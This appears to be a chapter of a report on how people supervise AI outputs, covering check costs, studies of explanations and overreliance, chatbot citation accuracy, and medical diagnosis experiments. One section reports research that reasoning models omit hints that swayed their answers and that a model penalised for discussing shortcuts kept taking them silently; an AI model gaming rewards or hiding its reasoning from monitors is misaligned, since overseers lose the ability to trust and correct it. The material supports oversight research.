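An easy way to check the output may not be enough either, because supervisors may also need a reason to start checking. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in both tasks. Omitting part of an explanation should make checking harder, so the benefit probably came from making people think about the problem.

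### When a check is worth its cost

A deployer can turn this weighing of costs and benefits into a rule. A check pays when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose a system gets 5% of its decisions wrong, each error costs 2,000 euros, and a check catches 80% of the errors. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × 2,000 = 80 euros per case, so it is worth doing if it costs 10 euros of an officer's time. Analysing each case again from scratch for 150 euros would lose money, because even catching every error would save only 100 euros per case.

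If the 150-euro reanalysis is the only way to verify an output, checking costs more than it saves, so errors go uncaught. An explanation that makes the 10-euro check possible is worth 70 euros per case.

The result depends on the error rate. At 1%, the same check is worth 16 euros, but at 0.5% it is worth only 8 euros, which is less than it costs. If a system is accurate, checking every case can therefore cost more than it saves, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before. The deployer could then focus on cases where errors are more common. If files with missing data have an error rate of 20%, a check that catches 80% of the errors is worth 320 euros, and even the full reanalysis saves more than it costs if it catches that many.

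The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check leads the officer to reject 2% of the correct outputs, and each of those mistakes costs 500 euros, false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.02 × 500 = 9.50 euros per case and reduce the check's value from 80 euros to 70.50. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the loss exceeds the gain whenever an officer reverses more correct outputs than wrong ones, as in the earlier example with 1,000 applications.

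The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. A wrong refusal may cost the applicant 2,000 euros and the town very little, and the officer who spends time checking gains nothing from catching the error. The bonus experiment suggests that such an officer will check less, even where checking would be better for everyone overall. A deployer that counts only its own losses will also make too few checks. Where the law requires a check, as it does for many biometric matches, the deployer can't use the rule to skip it.

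Both the error rate and the catch rate are hard to estimate without learning how past decisions turned out, but a rough range is often enough. With the other figures unchanged, the 10-euro check saves more than it costs if it catches more than 10% of the errors.

### Why the average gain is small

Experiments on ordinary explanations show little benefit on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. In comparisons with 4,589 participants, people given both predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people given no support. That figure combines the benefits of the prediction and the explanation.

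Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with prediction-only support, in studies with 7,706 participants. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain is less than one point. Among studies with a low risk of bias, the estimate was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

The estimate has changed little as the evidence has grown. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.07 from nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) reported 0.09 from 14. Both margins of error included zero.

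Haag also compared three types of explanation. The gain was 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output. The differences between the types were not statistically significant.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Fok and Weld. Their argument implies that some types of explanation should be easier to verify than others, but the same type can be verifiable in one task and not in another. For example, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a reliable encyclopedia, but can't confirm whether a reviewer liked a film from highlighted phrases in the review. Haag similarly suggests that the benefit depends on how well the explanation fits the task.

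The meta-analysis doesn't strongly support the verifiability argument either. It included only studies with at least one of the three types, none of which is a drawn solution or a quoted source. Fok and Weld would predict a small gain from such a sample, but so would anyone who thinks explanations rarely help. To decide between the two views, someone would have to rate each study for verifiability without seeing its results, and then compare the gains.

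An average gain in accuracy also doesn't show whether people caught more errors. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps with Siemens factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and 113 radiologists looking for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the system's score, either alone or with a heat map. With the heat map, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without a problem, rose from 88.6% to 96.3% among the workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists.

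| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: system errors overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers: correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Radiologists: system errors overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiologists: correct outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |

With heat maps, the factory workers caught more errors but the radiologists did not. The radiologists' accuracy rose because they followed more of the correct outputs. One likely reason for the difference is that the workers also had a photo of a faultless product, so they could see at once whether a component was missing, whereas a shadow on an X-ray takes more interpretation.

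### Whether an explanation can help without verifying

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to be useful. They begin with a mathematical result about explanations that a program computes from the case data and the system's output:

best result with data, output and explanation = best result with data and output

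Such an explanation adds no information, so it would not help an ideal decision-maker. It can help real people because they overlook or misuse some of the data. An explanation might draw their attention to that data without proving anything about the answer. Even a warning that the system is unreliable could help by prompting people to use their own knowledge.

The result assumes an ideal decision-maker who needs no time to think. Such a person would see the way through a maze immediately and have no use for a drawn path. Fok and Weld are concerned with people for whom solving a problem takes considerable effort. The result also doesn't cover explanations that bring in outside evidence, such as the study reports behind a drug recommendation.

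Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the system's answer raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by about 7. Random highlights can't help people verify an answer or find the right evidence. People may have been more willing to follow a system that was better at the task than they were, which would improve their decisions without making them better supervisors.

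The objection is right about decisions in general, but it applies less to catching errors. Suppose a factor list leads the benefits officer to look up two changes of address in the population register and discover a duplicate. The register verifies the error, and the list only makes it easier to find by showing the officer where to look. This is close to what Fok and Weld ask of an explanation.

### A test for deployers

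Before relying on explanations, a deployer can take a few real outputs to the people who will supervise the system and ask:

1. What fact would make this output right or wrong, and can anyone establish it now?
2. Does the explanation lead to evidence of that fact, and would this supervisor recognise it?
3. If the output were wrong, what would the supervisor see that looks different?
4. How long does the check take, compared with working out the answer without the system?

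A bank's system might rate a loan applicant as a high default risk and list the weights of the main factors, including a missed payment. The score predicts whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can check yet. Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical files will get the same recommendation, even if one later repays and the other defaults. No explanation computed from those files could be used to distinguish the two applicants.

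The clerk can still check the inputs, and might find that the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Suppose bad data causes a quarter of the wrong scores and the clerk finds 80% of those. The check then catches 20% of all errors, and with the earlier figures it is worth 0.05 × 0.20 × 2,000 = 20 euros. If it costs 10 euros, it is worth doing, but it misses four out of five wrong scores. The bank should treat it as a check of its data and assess the accuracy of the scores over many loans.

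A heat map on a scan makes the output easier to check, because the lesion is either there or not, although confirming it may take another scan or a biopsy. The coloured area shows a radiologist where to look, and if it falls on an artefact outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the output. But if the system misses a lesion, the map may leave that spot uncoloured, and the radiologist can find it only by reading the whole image. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists recognised 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had the map. The hospital shouldn't use the map as a reason to cut reading time. The map doesn't let a receptionist at the same hospital check the output at all, because a layperson can't tell a lesion from a harmless shadow.

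Quoting a contract clause can make an answer quick to check. Suppose a system's answer is that a customer may cancel with 30 days' notice, and it quotes clause 14.2. The supervisor can find the clause in the contract in a minute or two, whereas reading the whole contract might take an hour. If the clause doesn't exist or requires 90 days, the error is obvious. A layperson can do this, but may need a lawyer if the right to cancel depends on a term such as "material breach".

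Even if the system quotes the clause that sets the notice period, a later amendment may have changed it, so the supervisor should also check for amendments. If the system answers that the contract contains no penalty for late delivery, there is no clause to quote. The supervisor then has to read the contract, and the deployer should allow an hour for this.

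## Checking a language model's answer by its sources and stated reasoning

A chatbot can support its answer by citing sources, explaining why the answer is right, or both. A supervisor can compare the answer with a source because the source exists apart from the chatbot. The explanation comes from the same language model that wrote the answer, so it may repeat the answer's mistakes.

Suppose the benefits officer asks a chatbot whether an applicant must declare a small inheritance. The chatbot answers that amounts under 5,000 euros don't count (a rule made up for this example) and links to a page of official guidance. Before relying on the answer, the officer needs to know whether the page exists, contains the rule and is reliable, and whether the rule settles this applicant's case.

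### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

Opening the link is the easiest check, though some lawyers have skipped it and cited invented cases in court filings. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3–13% had no copy in the Internet Archive and so probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and some may have been real pages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that only 1–2% of citations were invented, but it used different systems and methods, so the lower figure doesn't prove that chatbots have improved.

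Software can do most of the link checking. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses, the share of confirmed dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. The officer's time is better spent checking what the linked pages contain.

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the claim that cites it. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then used a language model to compare each claim with its cited page. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases.

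Those last figures may be too low. The judging model marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or if the support was unclear. It also treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was meant only for the last one. People reviewed just 50–100 of the judgments, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the test. But far more pages were on topic than supported the claim (87% against 39% for GPT-5 Mini).

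Letting models do more research made their citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. A deployer whose staff have to check the answers may therefore do better to ask several narrow questions than to request one long report.

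Long reports also take a long time to check. If each citation takes five minutes, a report with 40 takes more than three hours. The officer could check five at random. If only 60% of the citations support their claims, the chance of finding at least one that doesn't is 1 − 0.60⁵, or about 92%. If 95% do, the chance is only 23%. A small sample can therefore reveal that a report is unreliable, but it can't establish that a report is reliable or show which of the unchecked claims are wrong.

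### Whether the source is reliable and settles the question

Chatbots tend to cite the more popular websites among their search results, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, which measured popularity by a site's rank on the Tranco list. The officer needs the current regulation even if hardly anyone visits the page, so popularity is a poor guide. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to the discussion site Reddit, where a claimant's account of the inheritance rule might be accurate, outdated or about another country.

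A citation doesn't indicate that an answer is right either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models cited at least one web address in about 85–98% of their answers to news questions, but the models that cited more often were not reliably more accurate.

Even an accurate quotation from a reliable source can mislead. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) included the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that attributed it to a professor. In the original passage, it applied only to badly placed windmills, and a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

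The guidance page could mislead the officer in the same way if it gave the 5,000-euro rule and then an exception for people who were already receiving the benefit when they inherited. The officer would find the exception by reading the next paragraph, and would know from experience that such rules often have exceptions. A layperson who searched the page for "5,000" might stop at the rule.

### How often people open the sources

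Most people don't open the sources cited in an AI-written answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above its results, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. These were everyday searches by people with no duty to check anything, so a supervisor might well check sources more often.

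In a small study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, students rarely clicked on chatbots' references even when asked to judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers had 12 students evaluate answers from nine chatbots and did not mention the references. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the answers.

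In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, 64% of the 208 participants opened both available documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The documents opened on the same screen as the AI's verdict, so nobody had to leave the page or search a long website. The task may also have made people more careful, because they had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Still, a deployer can easily copy the same-screen layout by showing the relevant passage next to the answer.

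### Explanations, sources and contradictions compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question, and showed them the responses of a fictional chatbot, Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a written explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

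| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When sources came with an explanation, people accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they had neither.

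Acceptance of wrong answers is high in every column partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. For these questions, the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. On the other hand, the links were all real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. Sources would probably help less in a chatbot whose citations often fail to support its claims.

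A deployer that looked only at average accuracy could draw the wrong conclusion from such a test. With Theta right half the time, people answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. Suppose they had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a system that is right 90% of the time:

sources only: 0.90 × 73.4% + 0.10 × 31.8% = 69.2%

explanation only: 0.90 × 78.2% + 0.10 × 17.2% = 72.1%

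If 90% of the answers were right, people would judge them more accurately with explanations than with sources, because explanations persuade people to accept answers. But they would catch only about 17% of the errors with explanations, compared with 32% with sources. Both groups would also be much less accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

When answers came with sources, participants opened at least one in 22–28% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. They may have been more careful to begin with. Most of them still got the question wrong, despite spending about twice as long on it as the others.

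People opened a source for about 25% of the wrong answers that had one, and they ended with the right answer in 37% of those cases. Opening a source was therefore followed by a right answer for about 9% of the wrong answers that had one (0.25 × 0.37). A deployer that relies on citations needs to increase both how often people open sources and how often they then reach the right answer.

Some errors could be spotted without checking a source. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the twelve for right answers did. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted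 itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

Looking for contradictions is a useful check for laypeople because it often takes only careful reading and simple arithmetic. But it would have caught only three of the twelve wrong explanations, and most people accepted those three anyway.

### Showing the evidence or describing it

A deployer can also choose whether to show supervisors the original text or a model's account of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested both options on 162 members of the public. Participants judged 15 answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation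 written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

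The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so the explanations might look like a bargain, with nearly the same accuracy in little more than half the time. The number of errors caught tells a different story. It follows from the averages, because accuracy minus acceptance equals the wrong answers people rejected minus the wrong answers they accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong:

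errors caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.30) / 0.60

For the explanation group, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.30) / 0.60, or about 40%. Irons and colleagues confirmed in a direct comparison that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups. The explanations offset this in the average by leading people to accept almost every right answer.

The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage in two ways. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A checker that was free to disagree would probably have helped participants more. The result applies best to a chatbot that defends its own answer.

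People who saw the paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers. A few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a list or a summary. On such answers, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation, and the paragraph group fell in between. For a question with a short answer, such as the 5,000-euro limit, the paragraph is probably enough.

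Warren and colleagues kept the evidence available to participants and varied the explanation. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and a figure for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group got no explanation, another got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Participants used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

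Explanations did not clearly increase overreliance when people could easily read the evidence, but they did make people read less of it. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55–57% of the time when they had one. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents helped. Choosing to do more research also falls short of finding the error, and participants made that choice for about a quarter of the correct verdicts too.

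The two experiments are consistent if explanations do harm when they replace the evidence. Irons and colleagues gave the explanation group no access to the article. In the other experiment, the explanations quoted the documents, so participants could compare the explanations with the documents, and some noticed when they didn't match. Theta's explanations and links fell between these cases, because the links led to other websites and the explanations didn't describe how those pages supported the answer. This suggests that the officer's chatbot should show the quoted guidance first and tie any explanation to its wording.

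People can also find evidence persuasive for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess where the documents came from, and some found documents with statistics more credible. A supervisor should therefore see each passage along with who published it and when.

### Why stated reasoning may not describe how the answer came about

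A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the explanation comes after the answer, the model writes text that fits the answer it has already given. This process does not require the model to refer back to the calculation that produced the answer.

Researchers can get a language model to justify almost any answer. To create Theta's explanations, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer to each question was correct. These explanations resembled the ones it gave when they simply asked the question, so someone reading only the explanation couldn't tell whether the model had come up with the answer itself or been given it.

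Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can improve the answer, because the model builds on what it has written, but the reasoning may omit something that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

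A supervisor who read the reasoning would have seen what looked like an ordinary solution. The percentages show that reasoning can leave out what changed the answer, but they don't measure how faithful reasoning is in general, because the models date from early 2025 and the test covers only one kind of omission.

Training can make such omissions more common. Developers penalise a model during training for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

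The penalty had taught the model to write about shortcuts less, and Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A deployer could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If staff rate a chatbot's responses and mark down any in which it says it guessed, and the provider trains on those ratings, the chatbot may keep guessing but stop saying so.

Reasoning may also become a less useful record over time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

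### When it matters whether the reasoning is faithful

Fok and Weld's view implies that none of this matters much to the officer with the inheritance question. If the current guidance contains the 5,000-euro rule and no exception applies, the answer is right, however the model reached it. Their view is correct for a single answer that the supervisor can verify.

Their argument is weaker for a deployer deciding how far to trust the system in future. Suppose the chatbot handles 500 questions a month, and its reasoning always begins with a statement that it has consulted the current guidance. In December the officer checks 50 answers and finds no errors. On 1 January the limit changes to 3,000 euros. The chatbot's answers will change too if it really consults the guidance, but if it recalls the old rule from its training and adds a link, it will start giving wrong answers.

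The December checks can't distinguish between these possibilities, because both produce correct answers with correct links. Faithful reasoning would have revealed the difference in advance, but the deployer can't assume that the reasoning is faithful, so it should test the behaviour directly. It could give the chatbot a copy of the guidance with the limit changed to 4,000 euros and see whether the answer changes. This reverses the hint experiment, because it adds something that should affect the answer.

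Faithfulness also matters when the model's reason is itself objectionable. If a model summarises a job application unfavourably because of the applicant's name, every sentence in the summary may be accurate. The summary is unfair because of what it includes, and the model's stated reasoning is unlikely to mention the name. The deployer can submit the same application under different names and compare the summaries, but a supervisor who reads only one summary cannot make that comparison.

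The officer can ignore the model's stated reasoning once the source has settled the question. If no source can settle it, the reasoning may still give the officer ideas about what to look up, but it can't replace looking things up. Whoever monitors the system shouldn't use the stated reasoning to predict where the system will fail.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An AI system can give a right answer with a wrong explanation, or a wrong answer with a right one. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied what people do when only one of the two is correct. They asked 136 people with some interest in birds or nature to identify the species in 12 photographs. The researchers used a quiz to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the system's answer with an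 explanation, and answered again.

The explanation was either a written description of the bird or three supposedly similar pictures. Each participant saw three photographs for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation. A correct explanation matched the species the system had named, even if that species was wrong. An incorrect description might mention a grey head on a bird that doesn't have one, and an incorrect set of pictures included at least two that showed other species.

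When participants had made a mistake and the system was right, an incorrect explanation made them less likely to accept the correction. Non-experts accepted correct advice 26 percentage points less often with incorrect pictures than with correct ones, but only 3 points less often with incorrect descriptions than with correct ones. They may not have known enough about the birds to notice a false detail in a description, whereas it is easy to see when three pictured birds look different from one another.

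The pattern was the opposite when the system's advice was wrong. Experts who had identified the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time if the pictures were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if the pictures all showed the species the system had wrongly named. A consistent explanation for a wrong answer thus led more experts to abandon a correct one. The groups were small, including only 25 non-experts who saw pictures, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

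Spitzer and colleagues made flawed explanations equally common with right and wrong advice, so a flaw did not indicate that the advice was wrong. The participants still treated it as a sign of a wrong answer. Theta's contradictions, by contrast, appeared only with wrong answers. How a supervisor should react to a flaw depends on which of these cases their system more closely resembles.

Suppose the officer's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The explanation contains an obvious mistake for 25% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, so 25 wrong answers and 45 right ones have flawed explanations. Rejecting all 70 would throw out more right answers than wrong ones, even though an answer with a flawed explanation is several times more likely to be wrong. The officer should open the source for those 70, and shouldn't assume that the other 930 are right, since 75 of them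 are wrong.

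## Making explanations usable by laypeople

Deployers often try to help lay supervisors by putting explanations into plain words. This makes people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested members of the public and doctors on photographs of skin, and found that written explanations affected the two groups differently.

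### Moles, melanomas and four kinds of support

In the first experiment, 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first learned the usual warning signs, such as an uneven border or several colours, and answered two practice questions. Each then judged 12 photographs with the help of an AI model that classified 10 of the 12 correctly.

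The researchers gave each participant one of four kinds of support: the model's prediction with a confidence figure, a heat map, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation. A language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations but did not contribute to the diagnosis. The researchers instructed it to explain the given diagnosis briefly to a layperson, using only the photograph, and gave it the same instructions when the diagnosis was wrong.

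The table shows by how many percentage points people's accuracy changed once they had the AI's support.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for that version: 13.4 and 21.1 points for written explanations, and 14.6 points for wrong predictions alone.

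The kinds of support that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. With written explanations, both the gain and the loss were about 50% larger than with the prediction alone. This is consistent with the explanations mainly making people follow the model more often. If they had helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, the gain would have been larger but the loss smaller.

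The comparison between the written explanation and the bare prediction is less certain than it appears in the table. Neither the larger gain nor the larger loss was statistically significant on its own. However, written explanations did widen the gap between people's results when the model was right and when it was wrong, and this effect was significant at about the 3% level.

### Why average accuracy favours the explanation

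Suppose a deployer repeated the test with 1,200 photographs and the model was again right about five out of six.

| | Prediction only | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (1,000): right judgments gained | 86 | 134 |
| AI wrong (200): right judgments lost | 29 | 42 |
| Net gain | 57 | 92 |

The net gains are 4.7% and 7.7% of all the photographs, close to the averages Xu and colleagues report. A deployer that looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanation.

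Each photograph had only two possible answers, so anyone who judged one correctly when the model was wrong had caught the model's error. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people with the written explanation therefore caught 13 fewer errors out of 200 but made 48 more correct judgments when the model was right.

How accurate must the model be for the explanation to win on average? If *p* is the share of photographs that the model gets right, and the effects stay constant, the two kinds of support are equal when

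*p* × 13.4 − (1 − *p*) × 21.1 = *p* × 8.6 − (1 − *p*) × 14.6

*p* × 4.8 = (1 − *p*) × 6.5

*p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%

A model that is right 58% of the time would make these people about 1.3 points less accurate than they were alone, whether they saw the bare prediction or the written explanation. The bare prediction starts to help only when the model is right about 63% of the time. So whenever the model is accurate enough for the bare prediction to help, people will be more accurate on average with the written explanation.

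A more accurate model would strengthen that preference. If the model were right 95% of the time, the explanation's advantage would grow from about 3 points to 4.2, because there would be few errors left for people to follow. People shown the explanation would still catch fewer of those errors than people shown only the prediction. But these effects might change as the model improves, because people may follow a model more readily once they notice that it is usually right.

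The average also counts every mistake equally. The 48 extra right judgments outweigh the 13 missed errors unless each missed error does at least 3.7 times as much harm as each extra right judgment prevents. That is quite possible if the model's errors are mostly melanomas that it labelled harmless, because an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed cancer. In the experiment, the AI mostly reduced false alarms. With the four kinds of support combined, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not a significant change.

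### What the physicians did differently

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of 34 different skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points with it.

Physicians did best with the prediction alone, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and worst with the written explanation, which raised it by 17.7. The gap was not statistically significant, so the explanation may have made no difference. It didn't give physicians the extra help it seemed to give laypeople.

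Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians can resist the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy may have barely changed because it started at only 11.5% and had little room to fall. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another is no less accurate than before. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

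The researchers gave 320 medical students the same photographs to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. More students than physicians were right only when the AI was right, which supports the view that experience helps. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that this is because experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

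The physicians' caution also led them to leave out correct diagnoses. The model was right in about 79% of their cases, but they included the right diagnosis among their three answers in only about 60%. So in at least 19 of every 100 cases, the model gave the right diagnosis and the physician left it out. Reporting only the physicians' resistance to errors would miss this underreliance.

Written explanations made physicians' confidence match their accuracy much more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among laypeople, written explanations weakened this match when the AI was wrong. A layperson's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of their decisions someone else should check.

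### Poor explanations and early advice

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but agreed with one another only moderately. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 11 points more from written explanations than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar photographs. They accepted the right answer despite the bad reasons for it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

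Explanations that the dermatologists rated highly could do harm too. When the AI was wrong, laypeople lost about 12 points more with one of these written explanations than with a heat map. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can get a high rating because each observation in it may be true. In one case, the model labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the observation that one half didn't match the other. A layperson could see the asymmetry, but wouldn't know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

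For apps aimed at the public, Xu and colleagues suggest that similar photographs may be better than written explanations, because people have to compare them actively. Their results support this only in part. When the AI was wrong, laypeople lost 17.0 points with similar photographs, less than the 21.1 they lost with written explanations but more than the 14.6 they lost with the prediction alone.

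The researchers also varied when the AI's support appeared. Some participants judged each photograph first and then saw the support. Others saw it immediately, and later judged the photograph again with the support hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

Showing the AI's answer first may have made people more deferential. The share of laypeople who were right only when the AI was right was 8.4 points higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, but this figure is very rough because each condition had only about 19 physicians. The measure is also crude because the AI made about two errors per participant, so a person who misjudged two difficult photographs without its influence would count as deferential.

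The laypeople who deferred were less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% against 72.5% for the rest. So a deployer can't assume that the people who most need a system's help can also supervise it.

### Other experts and other laypeople

Experts sometimes gain more from an explanation than Xu's physicians did. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Each case included a scan and a short description of the patient. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

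Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just a diagnosis, but they did not catch more of the AI's errors.

| Share of diagnoses that radiologists followed | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
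| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when given step-by-step reasoning as when given almost no explanation. When a correct diagnosis came with incorrect reasoning, they still followed it 94% of the time. Each figure is based on only a few cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

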